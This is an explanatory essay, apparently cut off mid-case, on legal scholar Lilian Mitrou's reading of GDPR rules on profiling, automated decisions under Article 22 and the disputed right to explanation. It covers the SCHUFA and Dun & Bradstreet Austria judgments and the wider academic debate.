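# Lilian Mitrou on automated decisions, profiling and the right to explanation

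## Who is Lilian Mitrou, and which rules is the argument about?

Lilian Mitrou is a Greek legal scholar who works on data protection, the law governing what companies and public authorities may do with information about people. She is a professor at the University of the Aegean, a practising lawyer and the vice-chair of Greece's National Commission for Bioethics and Technoethics. Much of her recent writing concerns artificial intelligence and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation, which would let people demand the reasons for important decisions that software makes about them, such as whether they get a loan.

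Mitrou studied law in Athens and took her doctorate in Frankfurt under Spiros Simitis, one of the founders of data protection law in Germany. Her thesis covered the German and French models of data protection and the authorities that supervise it. She teaches law in an engineering department, and her University of the Aegean profile, *Mitrou Lilian*, lists many joint publications on subjects such as smartphone evidence and cyberattacks.

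Two of her earlier posts relate directly to the GDPR. From 1999 to 2003 she was a member of the Hellenic Data Protection Authority, the Greek regulator. In 2014, when Greece held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, she chaired DAPIX, the Council's working party on information exchange and data protection. The university's profile and *Lilian Mitrou*, a profile by ELIAMEP, the Athens think tank where she is a senior policy adviser, both list these posts. Both profiles come from institutions she works with, but they name specific posts and their dates match. ELIAMEP adds that she led the Greek delegation in DAPIX for the GDPR negotiations.

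She therefore had inside knowledge of the draft, which makes her an informed reader of the GDPR but not an authority on its meaning. Courts interpret the text that the legislators adopted, and the negotiators kept changing the draft for well over a year after the Greek presidency ended in June 2014. In June 2016 she became chair of the committee drafting the law to adapt Greek rules to the new regulation. She is now vice-chair of the thirteen-member National Commission for Bioethics and Technoethics under a ministerial decision of 15 May 2026, according to the commission's *Composition* page.

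### The four texts

Her view of automated decisions has to be pieced together from four publications, only one of which she wrote alone.

- Mitrou (2019), in *Data Protection, Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Services*, asks whether the GDPR is "artificial intelligence-proof". The study runs to about 90 pages and goes through the regulation's scope, its principles and the duties it places on organisations. One section covers profiling and the rights to human intervention and explanation.
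- Vorras and Mitrou (2021), in *Unboxing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence*, ask how far transparency can go when even a system's designers struggle to follow its reasoning, and discuss a standard that they call functional explainability. Apostolos Vorras had already written with Mitrou on AI and personal data in 2018. Their chapter belongs to a collection edited by Synodinou, Jougleux and colleagues, *EU Internet Law in the Digital Single Market*.
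- Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021), in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, consider how much room for judgement public officials should keep when AI takes part in their decisions. They presented the paper at a conference on electronic government in Athens that October. Marijn Janssen works at Delft University of Technology and Euripidis Loukis at the University of the Aegean. The argument draws mainly on administrative law and the rule of law.
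- Μήτρου, Ασσαέλ and colleagues (2026), in *[Πώς] μπορεί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να είναι ηθική και σύννομη;*, survey the ethics and law of AI for a general Greek readership. The title means "[How] can artificial intelligence be ethical and lawful?", and Μήτρου is Mitrou's name in Greek script. She coordinated the study, with fourteen contributors, for the Greek research organisation diaNEOsis, which published it in July 2026. Its sixth chapter deals with AI in public administration and includes a part on transparency and the duty to give reasons.

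The 2019 study is the most detailed of the four on the wording of the GDPR. Mitrou discloses in its first footnote that Microsoft commissioned it in 2018, and adds that the views are her own and do not necessarily reflect Microsoft's policy or position. Microsoft had an interest in the subject because it was selling a line of "cognitive services" under that name. These are ready-made AI functions, such as speech or image recognition, that developers build into their own products. The disclaimer cannot show whether the commission influenced which questions the study covered, so a reader has some reason to read closely the passages on what the law requires of suppliers.

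Mitrou notes in the study's abstract that the GDPR does not specifically address AI. Its drafters preferred what she calls "technology-independent" legislation, which regulates what happens to personal data whatever technology is used. The provisions at issue do not mention neural networks or machine learning, and they apply to a simple scoring formula as much as to a large model.

### Profiling and the duty to inform

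Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a lender's website. Software combines her income, address and repayment history into a score, compares the score with a threshold and rejects her within seconds. No employee looks at the file. Recital 71, a paragraph in the GDPR's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and Mitrou uses the same one.

Under the GDPR, the applicant is the data subject, the person whom the data are about. The lender is the controller, because it decides why and how to process the data. Its software profiles her. Article 4(4) defines profiling as any automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone. Its examples include analysing or predicting how well people do their jobs, how healthy or reliable they are, what they like, how they behave, where they go and what their economic situation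 is. A credit score estimates economic situation and reliability, so it easily fits this definition.

The definition does not make profiling unlawful. As Mitrou points out, the regulation has no separate set of rules for it. A lender that profiles people needs a legal ground and must follow the general data protection principles, as it would for any other use of personal data. Profiling also doesn't have to lead to a decision. A shop that sorts its customers into groups by predicted taste is profiling them even if it never uses the groups.

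Three provisions require the lender to tell the applicant something about its system. They differ in when they apply:

- Article 13(2)(f) covers data that the lender collects from the applicant herself, for example through the web form. It must inform her at the time it obtains them.
- Article 14(2)(g) covers data that the lender obtains elsewhere, for example from a credit reference agency. It must inform her within a reasonable period, and at the latest within a month.
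- Article 15(1)(h) is part of the right of access. The applicant can ask for the information herself, including after the refusal, and the lender normally has a month to answer.

All three require the lender to disclose that automated decision-making exists, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for her. These duties apply at least to the kind of decision that Article 22 covers.

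Under Article 13 the lender owes this information when it collects the data, before there is a decision to explain. It can only describe in general how the system works: which kinds of data count, roughly how the score is produced, and what a low score leads to. Lawyers call this an *ex ante* explanation. An *ex post* explanation concerns one decision already taken, for instance that this applicant's score fell below the threshold mainly because of two missed payments. Article 15 lets the applicant ask after a decision, when an *ex post* explanation is possible, but it uses the same words as Article 13. Scholars disagree about whether those words require more of the lender once a decision exists.

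### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

Articles 13 to 15 are about information. Article 22 is about the decision itself.

Paragraph 1 entitles the data subject not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing", which can include profiling, if that decision produces legal effects for her or "similarly significantly affects" her. The loan refusal appears to meet both conditions, because no human took part and Recital 71 treats such a refusal as an example of a significant effect, even though it may leave her legal rights unchanged. If a loan officer had seriously reconsidered the file before rejecting it, the decision would not have been solely automated and paragraph 1 would not apply.

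Paragraph 2 removes the protection in three situations. A lender may take a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion in connection with the second exception. Mitrou shortens the contract exception to necessity for "the performance of a contract", leaving out "entering into". The omission matters because a loan applicant has no contract yet. Under the full wording, the lender can argue that it needs automation to deal with her application at all, though it must still show that this is necessary and not just convenient.

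Under paragraph 3, a lender that relies on the contract or on consent must take suitable measures to protect the data subject's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. These must include "at least" the right to obtain human intervention by the controller, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. The refused applicant can thus insist that a person deal with her case, tell that person about, say, an error in her repayment history, and dispute the outcome. When a statute authorises the decision, paragraph 3 does not apply, and the statute itself must provide the safeguards.

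Paragraph 4 limits the exceptions. Even where one of them applies, the decision may not be based on special categories of data, often called sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. This limit does not apply if the person has given explicit consent or if there is a substantial public interest with a basis in law, but both require suitable safeguards. So a lender that uses health data in its score cannot rely on the contract to justify it. It would need the applicant's explicit consent to that use, or a law that permits it.

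This wording is in force but may change. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Four days later, the European Parliament still had no position, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). In mid-November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the changes as planned.

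### The sentence in Recital 71

The three safeguards in Article 22(3) do not include a right to an explanation. The applicant may contest the refusal, but the provision does not oblige the lender to tell her why it refused. Recital 71 has a longer list of safeguards, which includes the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Vorras and Mitrou quote this passage from guidelines of the Article 29 Working Party, the body in which Europe's data protection regulators cooperated before the GDPR applied. The two lists compare as follows.

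| Safeguard | Article 22(3) | Recital 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific information for the data subject | No, but Articles 13 to 15 deal with information | Yes |
| Human intervention | Yes | Yes |
| Expressing one's point of view | Yes | Yes |
| An explanation of the decision reached | No | Yes |
| Contesting the decision | Yes | Yes |

The dispute over a right to explanation began with the phrase in the fourth row, which appears in no article of the GDPR. The recital's list also applies more widely, because its safeguards should apply "in any case", including to decisions authorised by statute. The phrase is not entirely clear, because "such assessment" could mean either the software's evaluation of the applicant or a human's fresh look after she has complained. On the second reading, she would receive reasons only for the human's decision.

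There would be much less to argue about if the sentence were in Article 22. EU legislation consists of recitals and articles, which have different legal force. The articles create rights and duties. The recitals come before them and give the legislators' reasons, which the EU treaties require for every legal act. The GDPR has 173 recitals and 99 articles. Its articles use "shall" for what a controller must do, while its recitals use "should". The EU institutions' drafting guide bars binding rules from recitals.

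The Court of Justice of the EU has consistently refused to treat recitals as binding rules. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), it held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that a preamble has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from an act's actual provisions.

If an article of the GDPR requires the lender to explain its refusal and the lender doesn't, the loan applicant can complain to the regulator or sue. Breaches of data subjects' rights fall in the GDPR's upper band of fines, so the regulator can fine the lender up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the obligation appears only in a recital, the lender breaks no rule by refusing to explain.

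A recital can still guide the interpretation of an article whose wording leaves room for it. In the guidelines that Vorras and Mitrou cite, the regulators used Recital 71 to argue that a person can challenge a decision, or give her view of it, only if she fully understands how the controller reached it and on what basis. That ties the explanation in the recital to the right to contest in Article 22(3), which is binding. But the guidelines, like the recital, do not bind the courts, so the applicant's lawyer would still need to base the claim on an article. The obvious candidates are Article 22(3), where the words "at least" leave the list of safeguards open, and Article 15(1)(h), where "meaningful information about the logic involved" might be broad enough to include the reasons for a single refusal.

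## When does Article 22 protect a person, in Mitrou's reading?

The right to contest a decision helps the loan applicant only if Article 22 covers the refusal of her loan. Mitrou calls this protection "quite narrow" in her 2019 study, and profiling alone does not trigger it.

### The conditions in the 2019 study

Mitrou excludes preparatory activities, such as creating the original profile criteria, from the scope of Article 22. In the loan case, the lender's analysts do this preparatory work when they decide to count missed payments and choose the threshold. They make these choices for all applicants at once, before this applicant has sent in her form.

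Mitrou adopts the standard for human involvement set by Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. Someone must have assessed the underlying personal data independently and must have the authority to re-examine the model's recommendation. A loan officer who clicks "confirm" on every rejection doesn't meet this standard, and neither does one who reads the file carefully but may not overrule the score. In both cases the decision is still solely automated, so the applicant keeps her protection. Datatilsynet also warns companies that they cannot escape the rules by fabricating human involvement, though Mitrou notes that others think the rules are easy to circumvent.

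Mitrou then cites Kuner and other data protection scholars, who point out that a person may be unable to review a process meaningfully if it combines third-party data, models trained elsewhere and opaque machine learning. This has two consequences that she does not spell out. If nobody can review such a system, no human involvement in it counts as meaningful, so more decisions fall under Article 22. But the human intervention required by Article 22(3) would then do little for the applicant.

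The GDPR does not define the effects a decision must have for Article 22 to apply. Mitrou links legal effects to a person's rights and duties, and Datatilsynet's examples include a ban on entering a country and decisions on unemployment benefit. Besides the refused credit application, Mitrou's examples of decisions that affect someone "similarly significantly" include online recruitment without human involvement and a fine based only on a speed camera's image. The fine fits better under legal effects, though, because it creates a duty to pay. She also cites the British regulator's suggestion that profiling with big data is likely to affect people significantly. If so, Article 22 would be less narrow than she says.

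Explicit consent is the exception that troubles Mitrou most. The GDPR requires consent to be informed, and she doubts that anyone can give informed consent to a process that may be inherently opaque. If she is right, a lender with an opaque model cannot rely on the applicant's consent and must show that automation is necessary for the contract or that a statute authorises it. Whether opacity rules out informed consent depends on how much the applicant has to know. An applicant can understand that a computer alone will decide, which data it will use and that it may refuse her, without being able to follow the calculation. Mitrou does not say whether that would be enough.

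Just after listing the exceptions, Mitrou writes "That means" and wrongly describes a right to object to processing as if it followed from Article 22. The right to object is a separate right under Article 21. It applies when the controller processes data for a task in the public interest or for its own or someone else's legitimate interests, and it covers profiling whether or not a decision follows. If the person objects, the controller must stop unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds. Mitrou places that burden on the controller only where it relies on legitimate interests, but Article 21 imposes it in both situations.

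The slip could mislead the loan applicant. If the lender processes her data because it needs them for the contract, Article 21 gives her no right to object, and she has to use the safeguards in Article 22(3). But she may have a right to object if a credit reference agency scores her on the basis of legitimate interests.

### Preparatory work after the SCHUFA judgment

Four years after the study, the Court of Justice of the EU had to decide whether a credit score is only preparation for a decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit reference agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks and other businesses. A bank had refused a loan to a person the judgment calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, it disclosed the score and the general method but withheld the data it had used and their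 weighting. SCHUFA argued that it only informed its business partners, and that they made the decisions.

In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court rejected that argument. It held that the automated calculation of a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was insufficient.

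The Court read the word "decision" broadly because, if only the bank's refusal counted, the agency would escape the rules on automated decisions even though its score had determined the outcome. Under that narrower reading, OQ could not have required SCHUFA to provide information about the logic involved, and the bank would generally not have had that information. A later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, addressed what an agency must disclose.

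The *SCHUFA* judgment is consistent with Mitrou's own example because it concerns the calculation of a score, which applies an agency's criteria to one person. An agency that is still choosing its criteria has not yet evaluated anyone. Article 22 covers a decision that affects "him or her", and it is hard to see how designing a scoring formula could be such a decision before anybody has been scored.

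Her general statement is harder to defend. She excludes all preparatory activities, and a credit score is preparatory in the ordinary sense, since the agency produces it before the bank decides. After *SCHUFA*, calling the score preparatory no longer settles whether Article 22 applies. A court has to ask how strongly the bank relied on the score, and the judgment sets no threshold for that. If the bank's staff weigh the score against other evidence and often depart from it, the score probably still counts as preparation.

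The judgment supports Mitrou on human involvement. Article 22 still applies to the score if the bank nearly always follows the score, even when an employee formally signs the refusal. Mitrou had followed the provision's wording and described it as a right of the data subject. The Court held that it is a prohibition in principle, so a controller can breach it even if the applicant has never heard of Article 22 and never invokes it.

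### What a public authority may automate

Public authorities can often rely on the exception for decisions that a statute authorises, but the GDPR does not specify which decisions a legislature should let software make. For Mitrou and colleagues, the answer depends mainly on discretion, the room that the law leaves an official to judge the individual case.

A German rule serves as a model. Under Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no room for judgement, either in interpreting the statutory conditions or in choosing what to do once they are met. For example, if a law grants a fixed sum to every student whose parents earn less than a stated amount, a computer can check the income and issue the decision. But if the law also lets the office pay students who would otherwise suffer "undue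 hardship", an official has to decide whether a particular student qualifies.

Mitrou and her co-authors accept full automation only where discretion is low or absent and nobody can reasonably expect negative effects for individuals or groups. Their test is looser than the German rule in that it tolerates a little discretion, but stricter in that it adds a condition about harm. Read literally, that condition would rule out fully automating many simple decisions. Refusing the student whose parents earn too much requires no judgement, but it clearly has a negative effect on her.

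Mitrou returns to this problem in the July 2026 study by Μήτρου and colleagues, whose sixth chapter she wrote alone. She reports a view that fully automated decisions are permissible only when they benefit the person, because automation curtails the right to be heard beforehand. She does not explicitly endorse this view. She also writes that automatic traffic fines are lawful only if people can challenge them, which suggests that she would accept some harmful automated decisions if people had a proper remedy.

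Mitrou and colleagues name four circumstances that call for more human control:

- The decision depends on many pieces of information, and some of them are unstructured or not known in advance.
- The system has derived its rules from past cases that did not include all of this information.
- It is unclear which law applies.
- The authority has to balance competing values, rights or interests.

In such cases they want AI only to give recommendations, or at least want a human to take part in the process. Applying one rule to everybody can be unlawful if the legislature meant officials to consider individual circumstances. Changes in the law also cause difficulty. In their example, a public body tested an AI tool for housing benefit applications and abandoned it because legislation changed so often that the tool could not estimate income in advance.

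They also want human control where the training data are unrepresentative or reflect past discrimination, and where a system keeps learning from new data and may treat similar applicants differently at different times. Supporters of automation reply that officials have prejudices too. The authors acknowledge this argument, and Mitrou repeats it in 2026, citing the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which accepts that algorithms can reduce bias in some circumstances. She answers that data reflect past prejudices, and that a pattern in a group does not reliably predict what one member will do.

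Mitrou's example of a system that went wrong is SyRI, which the Dutch authorities used to look for people receiving social benefits they were not entitled to. The Hague District Court ruled on 5 February 2020 that SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

In the 2026 chapter, Mitrou is more specific about which legal language is hard to automate, listing terms such as "public interest", "serious danger" and "urgent and unforeseen need". Some vague terms acquire a settled meaning through frequent use, and an authority can then standardise them, but others must be interpreted afresh in each case. She describes an emerging approach that either excludes AI from discretionary decisions in principle or requires legislation with safeguards for the people affected. The second option allows more use of AI than the German rule does.

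### Whether human reviewers notice mistakes

All these arguments depend on the assumption that a human who takes part in a decision can correct the software. Mitrou and her two co-authors, one of whom is Marijn Janssen, cite an experiment that gives reason for caution. Janssen, Hartog and colleagues published it in 2021 as *Will Algorithms Blind People?*

The participants had to reach the correct decision in a range of scenarios. The experiment compared people who had no algorithmic support, people who received suggestions from fixed business rules, and people who received them from machine learning. Some of the suggestions were wrong, so the researchers could observe whether participants noticed. Algorithmic support led to more correct decisions overall. Experience and explainable algorithms helped people detect wrong suggestions, but even experienced participants missed some of them.

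This is a serious problem for a rule that depends on human involvement. Suppose a loan officer studies the applicant's file and has full authority to overrule the score, but doesn't notice that the software has counted someone else's debt. Her review meets the standard that Mitrou took from Datatilsynet, so the decision is no longer solely automated and the applicant loses the protection of Article 22, even though the error remains.

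Human intervention after a refusal may work better, because the applicant can then point to the debt that isn't hers, help that the participants in the experiment didn't have. The experiment compared people with and without algorithmic support. It did not test full automation, so it doesn't show that authorities should remove people from the process. Mitrou and colleagues conclude that authorities may need further measures, such as training and a second reviewer for each decision, and may never avoid all mistakes.

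The same paper cites a more encouraging study by Criado, Valero and Villodre of an early warning system called SALER. They found that it had a positive effect on civil servants' work and discretion, because the staff saw it as supporting their decisions. That finding is about how officials saw their own role, whereas the experiment measured whether people recognised wrong answers. Officials may well feel free to disagree with a system and still miss its errors.

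In the 2026 study, Mitrou calls the psychological side of the problem automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's recommendations uncritically. She cites research in which people failed to intervene because they believed the system knew better, or because they were tired and had too many cases. She had raised a similar concern in a footnote to her 2019 study, where she quoted a Council of Europe report which pointed out that a subordinate employee may find it hard to depart from what an algorithm suggests.

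One response is Article 11 of Greek Law 5142/2024, under which the deciding body at the Hellenic Cadastre, the national land registry, does not have to justify departing from the AI system's recommendation. Mitrou takes this as a sign that the legislature understands the difficulty. If officials have to write a justification only when they disagree with the software, agreeing is less work. The Greek rule removes that extra burden, but it cannot help an official who has not noticed the software's mistake. It also differs from the 2021 paper, in which officials are expected to give sound arguments when they deviate.

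The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, addresses automation bias directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, interpret their output correctly and disregard or reverse it. Mitrou adds that overseers need competence, training, authority and support, and warns that oversight can otherwise become a pretence of control. In 2019 she asked for an independent assessment and the power to re-examine a recommendation. She now pays much more attention to whether people can use that power in practice.

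Her view of preparatory systems has also become more cautious. The AI Act exempts some systems from its high-risk requirements if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. The Fundamental Rights Agency wants this exemption interpreted restrictively, because tools that appear merely supportive can decisively influence the outcome. Mitrou reports this position and agrees with it in her chapter of the work by Μήτρου and colleagues. The exemption belongs to a different law from Article 22, but the reasoning is close to the Court's in *SCHUFA*.

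### The proposed rewording of Article 22

The Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a proposal that the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates to 19 November 2025. The Commission's version would begin by stating that solely automated decisions are allowed only on one of the three existing grounds, instead of opening with a right and then listing exceptions. It would also make clear that a controller can rely on the contract ground even if a human could have taken the decision.

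EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new opening wording would change less than that objection suggests, since a decision outside the three grounds would still be unlawful. The addition to the contract ground matters more. At present the loan applicant can argue that automation is unnecessary because the lender has employees who could assess her application, but that argument would fail under the Commission's wording.

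National governments appear to have resisted the change. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to their delegations on 20 February for discussion a week later. In March, EDRi welcomed a Council compromise that seemed to have removed the changes to Article 22's structure (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a revised text from Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, again described a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. That language is in a recital, so it does not settle what the article would say.

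In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White describes the main points of the position the governments agreed in October, including the definition of personal data and the use of data to train AI, but does not mention Article 22. The Parliament must adopt its own position before negotiations between the institutions can start. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, which wants simpler rules, reports in its undated article *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament paused its work after disagreements within its largest political group, the EPP. The existing wording of Article 22 therefore still applies as of early December 2026.

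Mitrou comments on the Omnibus in section 3.5 of the diaNEOsis study, which the chapter's title page credits to her. She finds it understandable that the EU wants to strengthen its economy, but criticises the Commission for proposing such broad changes without a full impact assessment, which the Commission said it had no time for. She also asks whether simplification might alter the core of individual rights. She focuses on the AI Act and how the Commission makes law, and she does not say there what she thinks of the new Article 22.

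## Does Mitrou find a right to explanation in the GDPR, and who disagrees?

A loan applicant who wants to contest an automated refusal needs to know the reasons for it, and Mitrou thinks the GDPR entitles the applicant to them. She took this view in 2019, during an academic dispute that she barely mentions, and her legal argument for it was weak. In 2025 the Court of Justice reached the same conclusion on stronger grounds.

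### The right announced and denied

The dispute began two years before the GDPR applied, when Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told machine-learning researchers that the law would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision.

Their legal argument is only a few sentences long. They note that Article 22 requires safeguards and that Articles 13 and 14 require "meaningful information about the logic involved", then move straight to what an explanation would have to contain. At a minimum, they write, it should show how the input features relate to the predictions. It could then show, for example, which features matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend loans for minority applicants. These are facts about the model as a whole, so the loan applicant could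 learn all of them and still not know which entry in her own file led to the refusal.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, built their reply on this difference. They separate an explanation of how a system functions from an explanation of a specific decision. The GDPR requires some information about the system, they argue, but does not require reasons for the specific decision. They examined three possible legal bases:

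- **The safeguards in Article 22(3).** The list does not include an explanation, which appears only in the non-binding Recital 71. They consider the article's minimum requirements unambiguous, so the recital has no gap to fill. They also object that it would be unfair to fine controllers for breaching a duty that the law has not clearly laid down.
- **The duties to inform in Articles 13 and 14.** Controllers normally owe this information before any decision exists, so it can only describe the system.
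- **The right of access in Article 15.** A person can use this right after a decision, so timing is not an obstacle. But the provision repeats the words of Articles 13 and 14, and "envisaged consequences" suggests a forecast. The German version refers to intended consequences, which also points to the controller's general plans.

They found further support in the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor. It already gave people a right to know the "logic involved", which most member states had taken to mean general information about the system. They argued that the GDPR offers only a limited "right to be informed".

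Wachter and colleagues' best evidence on Article 22 is its drafting history. In 2013 the European Parliament wanted to put a right to an explanation in the article. The Council's text of December 2014 put it in the recital instead, and the final regulation did the same. Wachter and colleagues infer that the legislators deliberately made the right non-binding. That is a good reason not to read the right into Article 22, but it does not settle what "meaningful information" means in Article 15.

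Their criticism of Goodman and Flaxman for mixing binding articles with Recital 71 is partly misplaced. The section on explanation in the 2016 paper does not cite that recital, and the paper notes that the preamble is not law. Their own title is also more absolute than their argument, since they accept that courts could one day require an explanation as one of the "suitable measures" under Article 22(3).

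### Useful information, or a different remedy

Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They found the right in Articles 13 to 15, whether or not one calls it a right to explanation. They argued that information is meaningful if it serves the person who receives it, and that it must at least enable her to exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law.

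This argument does not depend on Recital 71 being binding. The loan applicant has a right to contest the refusal, and to use it she needs to know something about her own case. A general account of credit scoring will not tell her whether to dispute her recorded income or a missed payment. The remaining objection is that Article 13 uses identical wording, but the same words can require more once there is a decision to explain.

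Edwards and Veale were less interested in whether the right exists than in whether it is a useful remedy. Their 2017 article, *Slave to the Algorithm?*, argued that it is "probably not the remedy you are looking for". Their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), calls the combination of Article 22 and Recital 71 a "strange mishmash" that cannot firmly be said to require an explanation. They think Article 15 may be more useful, because it is arguably less tied to solely automated decisions.

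Their main objections would remain even if the law were clear. They write that asking for personal data already takes so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders do it effectively. One person's explanation may also fail to reveal what is wrong. If a lender's model disadvantages women, this may become visible only when someone compares many applicants. For many people, the explanation will also come too late, after they have lost the loan or the job. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right that hardly anyone can use gives the impression that the problem has been dealt with.

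Edwards and Veale describe a 2016 French law that expressly gives people a right to explanation, but only against public authorities. On request, the authority must disclose how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, and what operations it carried out. It must also disclose the parameters and, where appropriate, the weights applied to the person's situation. Unlike Article 22, the French law covers software that merely assists an official. It would not help the loan applicant, because her lender is a private company.

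### Mitrou's argument

In her 2019 study, Mitrou treats the right to explanation as existing law. After listing the safeguards in Article 22(3), she adds that people may ask for further explanations, because under Recital 71 the data subject "has the right to obtain an explanation". The recital's wording is more cautious, since the safeguards only "should include" this right. She also reads another part of the recital as binding when she writes that the GDPR "requires" controllers to prevent discriminatory effects.

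Mitrou calls the right to explanation a specific form of the right to information, which data protection law already contained and the GDPR strengthened. She then derives people's claim to appropriate information from two principles, transparency after the decision and "algorithmic accountability". She supports the claim itself with a 2013 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, which predates the GDPR by three years and addresses a different subject, the purposes for which controllers may use data. For accountability she cites an article on TechCrunch, a technology news site, which has no legal weight.

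Mitrou could have found better support in the GDPR itself. Article 5 makes transparency and accountability binding principles. Elsewhere in the study, she writes that a controller demonstrating its compliance should be able to explain how it reached a particular decision. This still would not give the loan applicant a personal right, because the lender might satisfy Article 5 by explaining the refusal to the regulator. To establish a right for the applicant, Mitrou would have needed Article 15. She hints at this argument when she describes the right to explanation as a form of the right to information, but she does not develop it.

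Mitrou also does not answer the objection that recitals do not bind. Her bibliography does not list the 2017 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, and none of her notes on the right to explanation cites it. She does cite a later paper that Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote with Chris Russell, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), to show that a controller can explain a decision without revealing the inner workings of its system. *Counterfactual Explanations* repeats that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation, but Mitrou does not mention this. The critics she reports complain that the right would burden data-intensive industries and restrict automation, a complaint that presupposes the right exists.

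Surprisingly, the study does not discuss why the governments preferred to put the explanation in the recital. Mitrou chaired the Council's working party on data protection in the first half of 2014, a few months before the Council text that put it there, so she was well placed to discuss their reasons.

Mitrou plays a modest part in this debate. She cites Goodman and Flaxman and the 2017 article by Edwards and Veale in a footnote to the words "right to explanation", without mentioning that the two pairs disagree about the value of such a right. The contributions to the dispute from 2016 to 2018 do not discuss her study because she published it in April 2019.

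### Impact assessments and design duties

Mitrou is closer to Edwards and Veale on what else the GDPR can do. When she asks whether the regulation can cope with new technology, she names two tools, data protection impact assessments and data protection by design. Article 35 requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before high-risk processing. Under Article 25, the controller must also build safeguards into a system from the start and maintain them while the system is in use.

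In an impact assessment, the lender must describe the planned processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and choose measures to address those risks. It should also ask applicants or their representatives for their views where appropriate. If it cannot sufficiently reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before it starts the processing. Mitrou expects most AI applications that use personal data to need such an assessment. A lender that omits a required assessment risks a fine of up to 10 million euros or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

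A proper impact assessment could catch a mistake, such as attributing one person's debts to another, before the software rejects anybody. Article 35 also covers systems that Article 22 misses, because it applies to extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions, even if those decisions are not solely automated. If a loan officer genuinely reviews a refusal, Article 22 does not apply to it, but the lender must still assess its scoring system.

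Edwards and Veale value the same provisions because enforcement does not depend on individuals. They say the GDPR uses these provisions to encourage controllers to build less harmful systems in the first place. They also want more attention given to judicial review, repositories of models and agencies that act on behalf of users. Mitrou instead values the provisions because she doubts that legislators can keep rewriting the law as technology changes, and these provisions require controllers to examine each new system as it arrives.

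Mitrou acknowledges that impact assessments are limited, because forecasting is difficult and people often understand a technology's consequences only long after it appears. She wants controllers to update their assessments when a system changes, and to involve auditors from several disciplines when the risks are social or ethical. She does not discuss another limit, which is that the GDPR does not require controllers to publish their assessments. The loan applicant may therefore never see the assessment, and it cannot replace an explanation of why she was refused.

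Microsoft commissioned the study, but Mitrou's passage on suppliers shows no sign of favouring the company. She writes that a company providing cognitive services, as Microsoft does, must help its customers identify the risks and design measures against them. The main responsibility stays with the customer that uses the service as controller, which is how the GDPR divides it.

Mitrou differs from Edwards and Veale most over what individual rights can achieve. In her chapter on consent, she warns that online consent can become an empty ritual and reports the criticism that it has become a "fallacy". Edwards and Veale warn against relying on explanations by comparing them with consent. Mitrou never asks whether a right to explanation could decline in the same way.

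### The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The Court of Justice settled whether the right exists in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

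CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to withhold anything further. It lost in October 2019, and the decision became final. But when CK tried to have the decision enforced, the City Council of Vienna refused on the ground that the company had already done enough, although it had given her no new information since the court's decision.

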